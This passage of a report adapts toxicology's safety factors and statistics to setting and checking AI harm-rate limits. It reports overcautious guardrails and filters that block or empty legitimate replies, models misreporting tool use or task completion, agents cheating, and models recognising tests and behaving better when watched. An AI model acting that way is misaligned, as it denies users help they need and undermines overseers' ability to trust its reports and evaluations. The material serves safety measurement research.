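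The factor for sensitive people covers nearly all healthy adults, leaving out 162 in a million by one estimate. It works less well for newborns, who are among the people who most need it. One part of the factor, about 3.2, allows for differences in how fast people clear a chemical. In data on 44 drugs, 70% of premature babies in their first week took more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear a drug, but no children older than two months did.

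The factor for short studies has the best support. Bennekou and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,200 rat studies of 436 pesticide ingredients, in which the dose without observed harm was similar whether the study lasted two weeks or two years. They warn against using the factor of 2 for substances that build up in the body.

EFSA kept the factor of 100, partly because changing a number used worldwide would require international agreement. It also asked for an international group of experts to review the basis for the factor. After 70 years, toxicologists are still unsure about their best-known factor, and an AI company that used it would not even have the evidence on rats to support it.

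### The margin of exposure

For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, scientists generally assume that no dose is entirely safe, so EFSA doesn't set a safe dose. Instead, it calculates a *margin of exposure*, which is a dose with a known effect divided by the amount people consume.

Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025), in *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach*, explain that EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern if the starting dose is a cautious estimate of the dose that gives 10% of animals tumours. A factor of 100 covers the differences between species and between people. Another 100 covers differences in how well people repair their DNA and the harm already done at the starting dose. The margin helps officials decide which substances to deal with first, which the older advice to keep exposure as low as reasonably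 achievable did not, but a margin of 10,000 doesn't mean a risk of one in 10,000.

The same calculation could rank the risks of a companion chatbot. In the invented trial of daily use, the cautious estimate of the harmful dose was 40 minutes a day. Someone who uses the chatbot for 10 minutes a day has a margin of 4, while someone who uses it for two hours has a margin of 0.33 and is well past that dose. A person who uses three such chatbots for 10 minutes each has a combined margin of only 1.3, although each company would calculate a margin of 4. European regulators already combine margins for pesticides that cause the same kind of harm, and *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* reports that they set the threshold for the combined margin at 100.

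### Which gaps in AI evidence need a factor

At least six gaps separate the usual evidence about an assistant from the injuries that a limit should prevent:

| Gap | Evidence so far | Basis for a factor today |
|---|---|---|
| From test to real use | Developers can compare predicted rates with those after release | Measurement |
| From one reply to a long conversation | Failures rose 1.4-fold in replayed conversations and sevenfold in one test with a persistent simulated user | Measurement, for a few models |
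| From average to vulnerable users | Worrying conversations are more common among vulnerable users, but their injury rate is unknown | Mostly a guess |
| From weeks to years | Most trials lasted between two and six weeks | A guess |
| From English to other languages | A company can repeat its tests in each language | A guess until it does |
| From harmful reply to injury | Companies rarely learn what users did next | A guess |

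Part of the first gap needs no factor, because a company can correct for how rarely people send messages like the test prompts, as it would with an AILuminate score. In an example from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a model refuses 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm, and 0.05% of real messages are of that kind:

(1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 = 0.000011

That is about one failure in 91,000 messages. An uncertainty factor still has to cover how differently from the test prompts people write.

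Each language needs its own test and its own check against the limit, and a safety factor would be a poor substitute. If 90% of an assistant's users write in English, a high failure rate in Swahili would barely change the average. The difference between weeks and years of exposure is harder to account for. Toxicologists use a factor of 2 for this, but not for chemicals that build up. Emotional dependence may also build up over time, so the factor may not suit it.

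Most of these factors would only correct an estimate. According to *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells*, two of EPA's five usual factors reduce the projected risk, while the other three convert results from one situation to another. If an assistant fails three times as often in real use as in tests, dividing the limit by 3 only restores the intended level of protection. So a company that has divided its limit by 30 can't claim to be 30 times safer than necessary.

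### From one in 7.3 million to one in 219 million

Suppose the company allows for only two gaps. It divides its limit by 3 because real failure rates may be three times its predictions, and by 10 because some users may be ten times as easily injured as the average user (all figures for the assistant are illustrative):

7,300,000 × 3 × 10 = 219,000,000

The limit becomes one harmful reply in about 219 million messages. Across the whole service, that allows 333 harmful replies a year instead of 10,000. The company would have to cut its present rate by a factor of about 1,100 instead of 37.

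To see what the margin buys, assume that both gaps are exactly as large as the factors allow:

1. An assistant that just meets the limit in testing gives one harmful reply in 73 million messages in real use.
2. A user who sends 7,300 messages a year then has a one-in-10,000 chance of receiving one.
3. On average one harmful reply in 1,000 causes a serious injury, but for a sensitive user it is one in 100.
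4. The sensitive user's risk is therefore one in a million a year, exactly the level the company set out to guarantee. An average user's risk is one in 10 million.

The factor of 3 applies only to predictions. Once the company can count harmful replies in real conversations, it should compare their rate with one in 73 million. The factor of 10 still applies, because counting replies does not show which people are easily hurt.

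### Whether to multiply the factors

Allowing for all six gaps makes the limit almost impossible to meet. A factor of 10 each for vulnerable users and for the step from reply to injury, and a factor of 3 for each of the other four gaps, multiply to 8,100. The limit would then be one harmful reply in 59 billion messages, or about one a year from the entire service.

Multiplying assumes that every gap is as bad as feared at the same time. The alternative is to give each gap a range of possible values, with a probability for each, and carry all the ranges through the calculation. Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues (2023), in *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks*, describe an early version in which the true value has an even chance of being below about 3 and a 95% chance of being below 10. If the company treats its factors in the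 same way and the gaps are independent, it can be 95% confident with much smaller totals:

| Gaps covered | Factors multiplied | Ranges combined |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error and sensitive users | 30 | About 20 |
| All six | 8,100 | About 640 |

The reduction assumes that the gaps are independent, which is doubtful here because vulnerable users may also have the longest conversations and use the assistant for years. If the gaps all tend to be large for the same people, the right total is closer to 8,100.

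The choice of ranges matters just as much. Martin and colleagues reviewed estimates of how often toxicologists' factor of 100 is too small, which ran from under 5% of chemicals to nearly 40%. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that if people are unsure of the range itself, the range has to be wider and the factor larger.

The best argument for using ranges is that people must then state what protection the limit is meant to provide. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) requires three choices: how large an effect counts, what share of people may suffer it, and how confident to be that this share isn't exceeded. For the assistant, this might mean 95% confidence that no more than one user in a million is seriously injured in a year. In the paper's examples, the highest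 plausible dose was 40 to 60 times the lowest, an uncertainty that readers could not have seen from a single number.

Such calculations can also expose weak limits. Nielsen and colleagues report an analysis of more than 600 chemicals which found that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 people could be affected at most existing reference doses. For a few, the share could be as high as 62%. Some of the effects were mild, but regulators describe reference doses as unlikely to carry an appreciable risk.

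Regulators have been slow to adopt probabilistic methods. EPA has yet to formally adopt one, according to *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, which derives a limit for one industrial chemical both ways. The traditional factors gave 0.001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and the probabilistic method gave half that, so a probabilistic method does not always produce a looser limit.

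For AI, most of the ranges would be guesses too, and a computer simulation would only make them look more scientific. A company could reasonably start with a few simple factors, publish the reason for each, and replace them with ranges as it collects data.

### Time to react and protection every day

Margins in frontier safety frameworks mainly give developers time to act. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues advise developers to set the trigger at a "substantial" increase in risk, before the risk becomes "severe". For a model that anyone will be able to download, they suggest a trigger about halfway to the ability of a human expert, since the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released.

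The faster models improve, the earlier the trigger should be. For example, if a model's score on a dangerous task rises by five points a month and the developer needs four months to prepare safeguards, the trigger has to be at least 20 points below the dangerous level. Raman and colleagues add that the margin must last until the threshold's next review, because AI keeps getting cheaper and easier to use.

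Early warning helps less with routine harm because people are already getting hurt, and four months' notice would not help those injured in the meantime. The margin has to protect even the most exposed people on every day of use. When EPA reviewed the insecticide endosulfan, for example, it found that the most exposed 0.1% of children aged one to six took in more than the short-term reference dose. The agency therefore revoked the insecticide's use on certain beans, peas, spinach and grapes.

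The limit of one in 219 million would not pass a similar check. A sensitive user who sends 200 messages a day instead of 20 would face a risk of one in 100,000 a year, ten times the intended ceiling. The margin also shrinks if people start sending more messages, even if the model doesn't change.

One piece of the advice on severe events also applies to routine harm. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers may compare either the average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold, and that they should test more if the interval overlaps the threshold. For routine harm, the upper end is the better choice because using it gives developers a reason to run larger tests, as the benchmark dose does.

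### What too much caution costs

A wider margin usually makes an assistant refuse or redirect more people who needed an answer. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for an experimental guardrail, a program that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies before users see them.

Two trainee clinical psychologists on the research team decided the guardrail's four rules. One rule requires a crisis number in any reply to someone who seems to be in crisis. An AI model reads the message and the reply and answers 15 factual questions, such as whether the user mentions a lethal method, while a simple text search looks for the crisis number. The program then applies the rules. If the model can't answer a question, the program assumes the most cautious answer, so an unclear message counts as a crisis. The researchers, rather than the psychologists,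 chose this default, which acts as a safety margin.

The team tested the guardrail on 500 prompts that sounded risky but that most of a panel of AI safety models had classified as harmless. At first, the guardrail blocked 6% of the chatbot's replies. After the team revised the rules and reworded the questions, partly to define acute distress more narrowly, it blocked 16%.

The clinicians' new rules explain little of the increase. In 56 cases, the reworded question left the model unable to determine whether the user was in acute distress, and the guardrail blocked all 56 replies. If it had treated unknown answers as no cause for alarm, it would have blocked only 4.8% of the 500 replies. Because it treated them as cause for alarm, the guardrail also added a line recommending professional help to 359 other replies. Only 56 of the 500 passed unchanged.

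Lyu and colleagues told the two clinicians about these drawbacks, and the clinicians decided to keep the cautious assumption. That may be right if the assumption catches even a few people in danger, but the researchers have no evidence either way on whether it catches a crisis the alternatives would miss. Sending every unclear case to a person would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. The study covers one model, single messages and American crisis numbers, and the team doesn't consider the guardrail ready for use. Still, the study shows how a company can find the part of a safety margin that does the most harm. Here, a clearer question might fix the problem without reducing anyone's protection.

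Such a change would be easy to notice in the hypothetical assistant. If 1% of its 200 million daily messages resembled the test prompts, an increase in the share of replies blocked from 6% to 16% would mean another 200,000 blocked replies a day.

### Extra safeguards and usage limits

A company can also build a margin into the product. The assistant gives one harmful reply in 200,000 messages. If the company passed every reply through three filters, and each caught 90% of the harmful replies that reached it, the rate would fall to one in 200 million, close to the stricter limit.

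But filters tend to miss the same things. Lyu and colleagues compared their guardrail with an AI judge built on the same underlying model, and in one sample both missed the same three replies containing a numerical target, which the rules forbid in conversations about self-harm or eating disorders. If the second and third filters each caught only half of what reached them, the rate would be one in 8 million, which still meets the original limit of one in 7.3 million but leaves almost no margin. The company should measure how much each filter catches that the others miss. It should also count the harmless replies that each one blocks.

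Usage limits protect the heaviest users, whom a limit on risk per message protects least. A cap of 20 messages a day would bring the sensitive user who sends 200 under the ceiling. But it could also cut someone off during a crisis, and it wouldn't prevent a bad reply to the first message. A company could instead apply stricter checks as a conversation grows longer, or start a fresh conversation so that earlier mistakes affect later replies less. Either would add caution where failures are more likely without affecting people who ask short, ordinary questions.

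## Testing before release whether a system meets its limit

A test before release can easily show that an assistant breaks a strict limit, because a few harmful replies are enough, but showing that it meets the limit is much harder. In this report's illustrative example, the assistant may give at most one harmful reply in 7.3 million messages, or one in 219 million with a safety margin. Failures that rare will hardly ever turn up in a test of ordinary size.

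### How many clean messages a limit requires

Suppose a company tests n messages and finds no harmful reply. The true harm rate, p, may still be above zero, because the chance of n clean messages in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

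p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After n clean messages, the company can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/n. A limit of one in 7.3 million therefore takes about 22 million clean messages to support:

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean messages needed | Time the live service takes to handle as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 (the assistant's present rate) | 600,000 | 4 minutes |
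| 1 in 7.3 million | 22 million | 2.6 hours |
| 1 in 219 million | 657 million | 3.3 days |

A popular service has plenty of messages to test with, but someone has to judge the replies, and at a minute each, 22 million replies would take one person about 180 working years. A perfect score on AILuminate's much smaller set of 12,000 prompts would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only one in 4,000, and only for prompts like those in the test.

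Requiring a test with no failures can also reject good systems. An assistant that fails half as often as the limit allows would pass a 22-million-message test only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. A larger test that allows some failures is fairer. If the company tested 124 million messages and allowed up to ten failures, a pass would give it the same confidence that the system meets the limit, and the same assistant would pass about three times in four.

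The rule of three also assumes that the messages are a random sample of real use and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that long conversations and tasks done by agents violate the second assumption, because each step depends on what came before. A million messages from 1,000 heavy users contain much less information than a million messages each from a different user.

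### Concentrating the test on risky messages

A company can check fewer replies by testing the system on messages where harm is likely. If it reserves its whole allowance of harmful replies for messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts, as in an earlier example, the safeguard can fail on at most one in 3,650 of those messages. By the rule of three, if about 11,000 replies to such messages contained no failures, that would support the claim that the system meets this limit. One person could check that many replies in roughly 180 hours.

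*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to maths questions that models almost always answer correctly. For one model and one type of question, about 82% of the failures involved a single value in the question, such as the fraction 2/7. The method used such patterns to estimate error rates of around 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of only about 1%.

The test depends on the company first finding the risky messages. If its filter picks up only explicit statements about suicide, the test will leave out the vague hints that the assistant is most likely to miss. Other harms, such as wrong drug doses, would need their own tests and allowances.

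### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, the company's method for testing a new model on ordinary traffic before release. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. An AI grader then looks for undesirable behaviour in the new replies, and the share of replies that show it is the forecast of how often it will occur in real use. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on live conversations to check the forecast.

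OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it preregistered forecasts for 20 kinds of behaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. Across all the models it studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors could be roughly ten times larger than that.

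The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2, about 21 times as high. The safety margin for the invented assistant included a factor of 3 for prediction error, which would cover a typical error of this method but not the worst one.

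Most of the large errors arose because the simulation ran the model differently from the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that without this problem the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, and they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause. If the fix works, a factor of 3 may be enough for behaviours like these.

The simulation was most useful when a behaviour was changing. When the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 84% of the time. For disallowed content, it was right in 92% of such cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well overall, and the simulation gave the better forecast for only 11 of the 20 behaviours.

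The method's greatest weakness for testing strict limits is that, according to OpenAI, it can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The invented assistant's present harm rate is exactly one in 200,000. A simulation of this size might just detect the present problem, but it could not show that an improved model met a limit 37 times lower than that rate, let alone one 1,100 times lower.

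The forecasts also leave out much of the traffic. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The method regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to it or how a delusion might grow over the following weeks. A model that meets its limit on March's conversations might also exceed it in June, because Williams and colleagues found that a behaviour's rate often varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Updates to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of that variation.

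### What outside auditors can do with public data

Independent auditors normally have no access to private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with rates from OpenAI's own traffic.

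The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average, which is good given that the data was two to three years old. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly picked which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll found that its errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with agents, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, than for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such data include little of the long, tool-based work in which agents cheat. Auditors also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6-fold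 to 4.0-fold.

An outside auditor can therefore use public data to find common failures in chat and to spot a model that is much worse than its rivals, but the data is too small to certify a strict limit. Finding no failures in 100,000 conversations would support an upper bound of one in 33,000 on the failure rate, which is about 220 times too loose for the limit of one in 7.3 million. Finding none in all of WildChat would still leave the bound 22 times too loose.

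The auditor also couldn't tell how far off a forecast was. Sheahan and Carroll could measure their errors only because they work at OpenAI and had its production data. They don't know whether forecasts from WildChat are as accurate for other companies' models. To verify a strict limit, an auditor would need access to a company's own conversations, or at least to forecasts that the company published before release and checked afterwards.

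### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that gets a safe answer once may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers estimate this probability for every test question and look at how it rises among the riskiest questions.

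In an invented example, the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the number keeps halving, the riskiest question in 10,000 will have a one-in-100 chance and the riskiest in 100,000 a one-in-10 chance. To find the pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend the line to rarer questions.

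The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast what would happen with up to about 1,000 times as many. Most of the questions were AI-written attempts to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They did not test what happens when real users ask different kinds of questions from those in the test.

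Using this method for the invented assistant would require a large extrapolation, because the assistant handles 73 billion messages a year, 73,000 times as many as a test of a million. A tenfold error is also large when the company is deciding whether a model meets its limit.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, perhaps because of a more basic problem with small tests, which may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. If the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no formula can make up for the missing examples.

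Their solution is to retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 3.2 and changed the model little. But when they trained a model without a safeguard against making it more dangerous, it did become more dangerous, which was part of the reason the forecast improved. The model in that experiment was supposed to keep a password secret, and the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

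Other researchers are looking for ways to measure small probabilities directly with less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics and particle simulation that approaches a rare event in stages. Its results could serve as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated the risk of harmful replies for 30% of a set of 7,725 questions and used those estimates to predict the worst cases among the rest fairly reliably. However, the set consisted of 309 questions in 25 wordings each, so the two parts were unusually alike.

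In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies. The prompts come from a mathematical procedure, not from users, and the researchers warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Such methods can compare models, but a company can use them to check whether a system meets a per-message limit only if the prompts represent real messages.

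### No missed crises in 600 conversations

A reassuring overall rate can hide a high risk to the people who matter most, as a study of a mental-health chatbot already in use shows. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot, Ash, to find out how often a user mentioned suicide or self-harm and received crisis resources from neither the chatbot nor a separate program that displays a banner. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

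An AI judge read each conversation four times. In September 2025, one positive reading was enough to flag a conversation, but this produced too many false alarms for the clinicians to review, so in December it took three. Clinicians then read the flagged conversations that the banner program had missed:

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
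| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Caught by the banner program | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as involving suicide or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%, but many of the 800 conversations were false alarms. The clinicians confirmed only 80, which gives a rate of 3 in 80, or 3.75%. That rate is too high because it excludes every conversation that the banner program caught. If all 456 of those involved suicide or self-harm, the rate would be 3 in 536, or 0.56%. The true rate among flagged conversations that involved a risk is between 0.56% and 3.75%.

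The judge may also have overlooked some conversations, so clinicians read another 600, chosen at random, without knowing the judge's decisions. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, the rate of missed crises is below 3 in 600, or 0.5% of all conversations, with about 95% confidence.

Only 1% of the sampled conversations involved a crisis, so if 0.5% of all conversations were missed crises, the chatbot would be failing about half the people at risk. Calculating from the six crises alone gives a similar result. The chatbot handled all six correctly, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 54.1% to 100%, and it could be missing up to about 46% of crises. The other 594 conversations provide almost no evidence about how it handles a crisis, because they didn't contain one.

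To show that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of crises, the clinicians would need about 300 at-risk conversations with no misses. At a prevalence of 1%, they would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find 300. The judge could find them faster, but only if it doesn't overlook the same people as the chatbot. The study's lower estimate of three to about 5.5 failures in all 20,000 conversations assumes that Ash fails no more often in conversations the judge misses than in those it flags. That may be optimistic, since if a hint is subtle enough for one AI system to miss, another may well miss it too.

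The study still has an advantage over scripted tests, because real people express distress in ways that test writers are unlikely to think of. One user had invented a code in which colours stood for levels of suicidal risk. When the user later mentioned only the symbols and colours, the banner program did not react, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

### When the judge is wrong

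Nearly all of these methods depend on an AI judge, because people can't read millions of replies. VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, is one of the few whose developers have carefully compared the judge with clinicians. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on criteria such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the user to human help.

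The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the main AI judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. *VERA-MH* (2026), the main paper on the test, concludes from such results that users can generally trust the judge's ratings.

For a safety limit, however, agreement on the worst replies matters more than average agreement. When most clinicians rated a reply as having high potential for harm, the four AI judges that Bentley and colleagues tested agreed only 77% to 85% of the time. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, since their most common kind of disagreement was over whether a reply was best practice or potentially harmful.

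If a judge misses some failures, a test that finds none is weaker evidence that the system meets its limit. A judge that catches 77.4% of harmful replies would have to find none in about 28 million messages to support the limit of one in 7.3 million, compared with 22 million for a judge that catches them all.

False alarms push the measured rate the other way. When both error rates are known, a standard formula corrects for them:

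true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The judge in the study of Ash caught all six at-risk conversations in the random sample and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, a false-alarm rate of 0.84%. In December it flagged 2.24% of conversations under the same rule. The formula gives (2.24 − 0.84) ÷ (100 − 0.84), or about 1.4%, so roughly 140 of the 10,000 conversations involved suicide or self-harm.

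The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the judge caught only 54.1% of at-risk conversations, the low end of the study's interval for that rate, the estimate would rise to about 260. If its false-alarm rate were 1.9%, which is within the study's interval for false alarms, the estimate would fall to about 35.

The formula is unreliable for very rare failures because it subtracts two almost equal numbers. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.84% would wrongly flag about 185,000 of 22 million harmless replies, while the limit allows three harmful ones. The company would have to recheck the flagged replies, first with better judges and then with people.

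A forecast can also look more accurate than it is if the graders miss the same kind of harm before and after release. OpenAI used the same AI graders at both stages, so its median error of 1.5 measures how well the simulation predicted the graders' verdicts and would not reveal a harm they missed both times.

### What a crisis score measures

An AI judge can apply its criteria correctly and still produce a score that is a poor measure of whether a reply was good. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and finalised a checklist for each conversation. The best model satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. On individual criteria, a panel of AI judges agreed with clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

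Checklist scores were only weakly linked to clinicians' overall judgement. Clinicians said whether they would send each of 492 replies. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and the others met 58.2%. When one reply of each kind was picked at random, the one the clinician would send had the higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The clinicians agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict, so it is unclear whether the checklist is a poor guide or the clinicians want different things.

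Long replies tended to score higher because they had more room to satisfy the checklist. The top model wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the models overall, and fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length. That adjustment may be too harsh, since a reply needs space to name a crisis line and suggest a safety plan. But a company that trained its assistant to raise this score might make its replies too long for users who struggle to read even a paragraph.

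Tests that reward refusal can mislead even more. One model in the study, Claude Fable 5, returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts. Rein and colleagues attribute the empty replies to a safety filter that reacted to the wrong signal. It blocked 34% of replies to users who were growing more agitated, but under 1% of replies to users planning suicide. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have scored each empty reply as a success.

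A reply can also be cautious and still undermine treatment. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four models scenarios from a trauma therapy in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory. All four scored about 0.91 to 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But in the most severe scenarios, three scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, partly because they calmed the patient or inserted crisis hotline numbers when the exercise required the patient to stay with the memory.

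A company should therefore define a harmful reply in its limit as closely as it can in terms of the injury it wants to prevent. Replies that lack a crisis number are easy to count, but that count is a poor substitute for counting replies that left a person in danger without help.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge would give misleading results if the model behaved better during tests than with real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to say whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests, but mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, mostly when users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

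In tests designed to tempt the model into deception or cheating, its private reasoning dealt with how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but a monitor judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations. A low failure rate in a scripted test could therefore partly reflect a model behaving better because it recognised the test.

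Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. This is a strong reason to use replayed conversations rather than scripted prompts to estimate how often common failures occur. Scripted prompts are still necessary for dangers too rare to appear in a sample.

Agents are harder to test this way because they need files, websites and other tools that respond as they would in real work. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. At first, a model comparing real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original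 code and examples of past tool responses, among other things, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A company could use such a simulation to estimate before release how often an agent cheats, but only on the kinds of work in the company's records.

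## Checking after release whether the limit protects people

Once an assistant is in use, the company can count its harmful replies instead of predicting them. The count shows whether the assistant is within its limit, but not whether the limit is strict enough. If harmful replies injure people ten times as often as the company assumed, an assistant could stay within its limit every day and still cause ten times the agreed number of injuries. To check whether the limit is strict enough, someone has to find out what happened to the users.

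### Tolerances around a normal rate

For standing conditions, which have no single incident to report, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*. A tolerance is a band around the normal harm rate, and someone has to investigate when the rate leaves the band. They would introduce it in this order:

1. Developers agree on categories of harm.
2. They measure the rate in each category continuously.
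3. They set triggers, such as a spike above the baseline, a sustained rise over a fixed period, or the crossing of a threshold for one kind of harm.

Banks had to agree on categories of loss before they could monitor tolerances for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet agreed on categories of harm. OpenAI counts signs of conditions such as psychosis, while Anthropic counts "disempowerment potential", a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These categories overlap, but nobody can add or compare the figures.

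Continuous measurement is missing too. Anthropic's researchers found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Checks against a tolerance should catch that kind of sustained rise, but this one was found in a one-off research paper.

Finance offers two precedents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has numerical thresholds for technical incidents at financial firms. Gomez and colleagues list these:

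- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- two or more EU countries affected
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

These thresholds suit outages better than routine harm. The invented assistant gives about 1,000 harmful replies a day (all figures for it are illustrative), so it would always meet the thresholds for duration and countries. It would never harm close to 10% of its users in a day, but a running total would pass 100,000 people after about 100 days.

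The Bank of England's rules instead require firms to set an *impact tolerance* for each important service, which is the point at which a disruption to it becomes intolerable. A bank might decide that its customers can manage without card payments for a few hours but not for two days. Unlike a baseline, which reflects what usually happens, an impact tolerance is based on what customers can bear. For routine harm, the two can differ greatly.

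### A control chart for crisis replies

A *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, shows whether a rate has changed by more than chance would explain. Suppose 100,000 messages a day to the assistant show signs of suicidal thoughts, and it gives a harmful reply to 1% of them. Each week, reviewers read a random 4,000 of these replies and expect to find 40 harmful ones. The usual band is three standard deviations on either side:

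40 ± 3 × √(4,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 40 ± 19

So the company investigates if the count falls below 21 or rises above 59. It also investigates if the count stays above 40 for eight weeks in a row:

| Week | Harmful replies found | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 38, 43, 36 | Ordinary variation |
| 4 | 61 | Spike, so investigate |
| 5 | 37 | Back inside the band |
| 6 to 13 | 44, 46, 43, 47, 45, 48, 46, 44 | Sustained rise, so investigate |

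The counts for weeks 6 to 13 are all above the average, though no single one looks alarming. If the rate hadn't changed, the chance of eight counts in a row above the average would be less than one in 200.

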